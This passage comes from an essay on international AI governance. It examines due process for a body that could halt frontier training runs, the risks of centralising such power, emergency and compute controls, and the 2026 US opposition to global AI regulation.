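Nine days after the stop, the panel rejects the message as a ground for the order. It keeps the order in force because of the employee's report, which Tern has not explained, and sets a date for new tests. The tests find nothing, and Tern resumes training on the seventeenth day, having lost $17 million. The panel awards Tern part of that sum because the agency could have checked the date of the message. It awards nothing for the time the new tests took, since the employee's warning was a good reason to run them.

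Under the US–China draft, Tern could have received the same order without reasons. Its government could have complained within days, but if the message had come from American intelligence, the United States would have helped decide whether it was reliable. A government might also supply doubtful intelligence to slow a foreign competitor. The panel should therefore always learn which government supplied the evidence, even if Tern does not.

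The case is hardest when the message is the only evidence and its owner refuses to let Tern see even a summary. The agency should then be able to hold the run for at most two weeks while it looks for evidence it can disclose. This limit would occasionally let a dangerous run proceed. But in most cases the agency could treat the secret message as a reason to inspect and base its final order on what the inspectors found. Inspectors can examine code, logs and the model itself, whereas the sanctions committee often has little beyond intelligence about a person's past.

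### Whether a central regulator would concentrate power

An agency that can stop any large training run in the world would be powerful even if it behaved well. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares the advantages and risks of a single body by looking at earlier international regimes. A central body has more influence over governments. The WTO became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Small countries also spend less on attending one body than a dozen, and a single body is less likely to adopt conflicting policies. Under the fragmented environmental regime, the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases.

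With a central body, however, lobbyists need to capture only one institution, and its failure would affect everything it oversees. It may also adapt poorly to change and block better institutions. Cihon and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends on the design, and that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation. They also noted that dividing the work among several bodies does not reliably prevent capture, because powerful actors can afford to send people to every forum.

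Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse parts of their agreement, such as the tracking of researchers and the monitoring of training. They answer that without it, between one and ten people at a private company could control an aligned superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. If superintelligence is as near and as powerful as they think, this is a strong reason to have a regulator, but not to exempt it from review. They mention shared control among states, narrow authority and transparency as ways to prevent misuse of wider government powers, but the agreement's articles on training and disputes contain few protections for developers or the public.

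Some proposals would concentrate power further by having an international project build advanced AI itself. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours this over other feasible options, but lists concentration and abuse of power among the dangers of centralisation. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, nine founding countries, all wealthy, would ban advanced AI training outside the project, and each member's votes would depend on how much it had invested. A body that both owns the leading AI system and forbids competitors has a conflict of interest, which makes an outside reviewer even more important.

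The clauses above would work best against officials who make mistakes, hold grudges or exceed their powers in particular cases, and much less well against capture by strong states. A panel can annul an order that the agency made under improper pressure from Washington or Beijing, but it cannot give Kenya a seat on the council. The founders would have to do that through the voting rules. Ten elected seats, as in the agency draft, would give other countries some influence, and a majority vote would stop any single power from blocking a decision.

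Emergency powers are harder to control because the damage may be done before any hearing. Time limits and a duty to publish reasons afterwards help, but nobody can reverse a strike on a data centre. Under *Article XII* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, such an operation must end when the agency certifies that the threat is over, among other conditions, though a state that disagreed might continue. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a government from taking action it believes its security requires. The charter could at least leave the decision to authorise force with the Security Council rather than the agency. This would make a veto likely, but the body that carries out inspections would not also authorise attacks.

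Control of computing may be the greatest danger. Both drafts would deny non-members the chips that could be used to build superintelligence if left unsupervised. A country outside the treaty would have no right to start a dispute, and its hospitals and universities might depend on computing that members chose to sell. Even inside the treaty, a state that hosted most of the chips could ignore the panel. Three measures would offer better protection than another right of appeal: spreading supervised data centres across several regions, guaranteeing every country a minimum supply of computing for ordinary uses, and requiring more than one state's consent to cut anyone off. These measures would make supervision more expensive and give thieves more places to attack.

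### The American position

The United States government currently opposes any such regulator. On 22 September 2026 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Trump repeated the point on 19 November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the president as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", but Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" in place of "globalist". The second wording would also cover strict national rules, but under either one an international agency with power to halt training is unacceptable to Washington. Trump also said that AI had some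 bad elements that needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called at the same meeting for AI to stay under human control, but this is a much weaker commitment than accepting foreign inspectors.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) frames the agreement as a bargain between these two countries because they lead the field by a wide margin. Without the United States, an agency could not stop most of the training runs that worry its supporters. American companies have been somewhat more open to restraint than their government. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the idea but did not help work out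 the details.

Distrust between the United States and China could eventually make the four duties more attractive to both. Kingsbury expects an organisation's most important members to judge such procedures largely by what they gain or lose from them. If the United States joined an agency with China, it would want reasons and an independent appeal whenever the agency stopped an American company, and China would want the same for its own companies. The countries that signed the September declaration could also start without either power by applying common rules to models sold in their markets. American developers would then have a commercial interest in notice, reasons and review, as drug companies did when they pressed for procedural rules in trade agreements.
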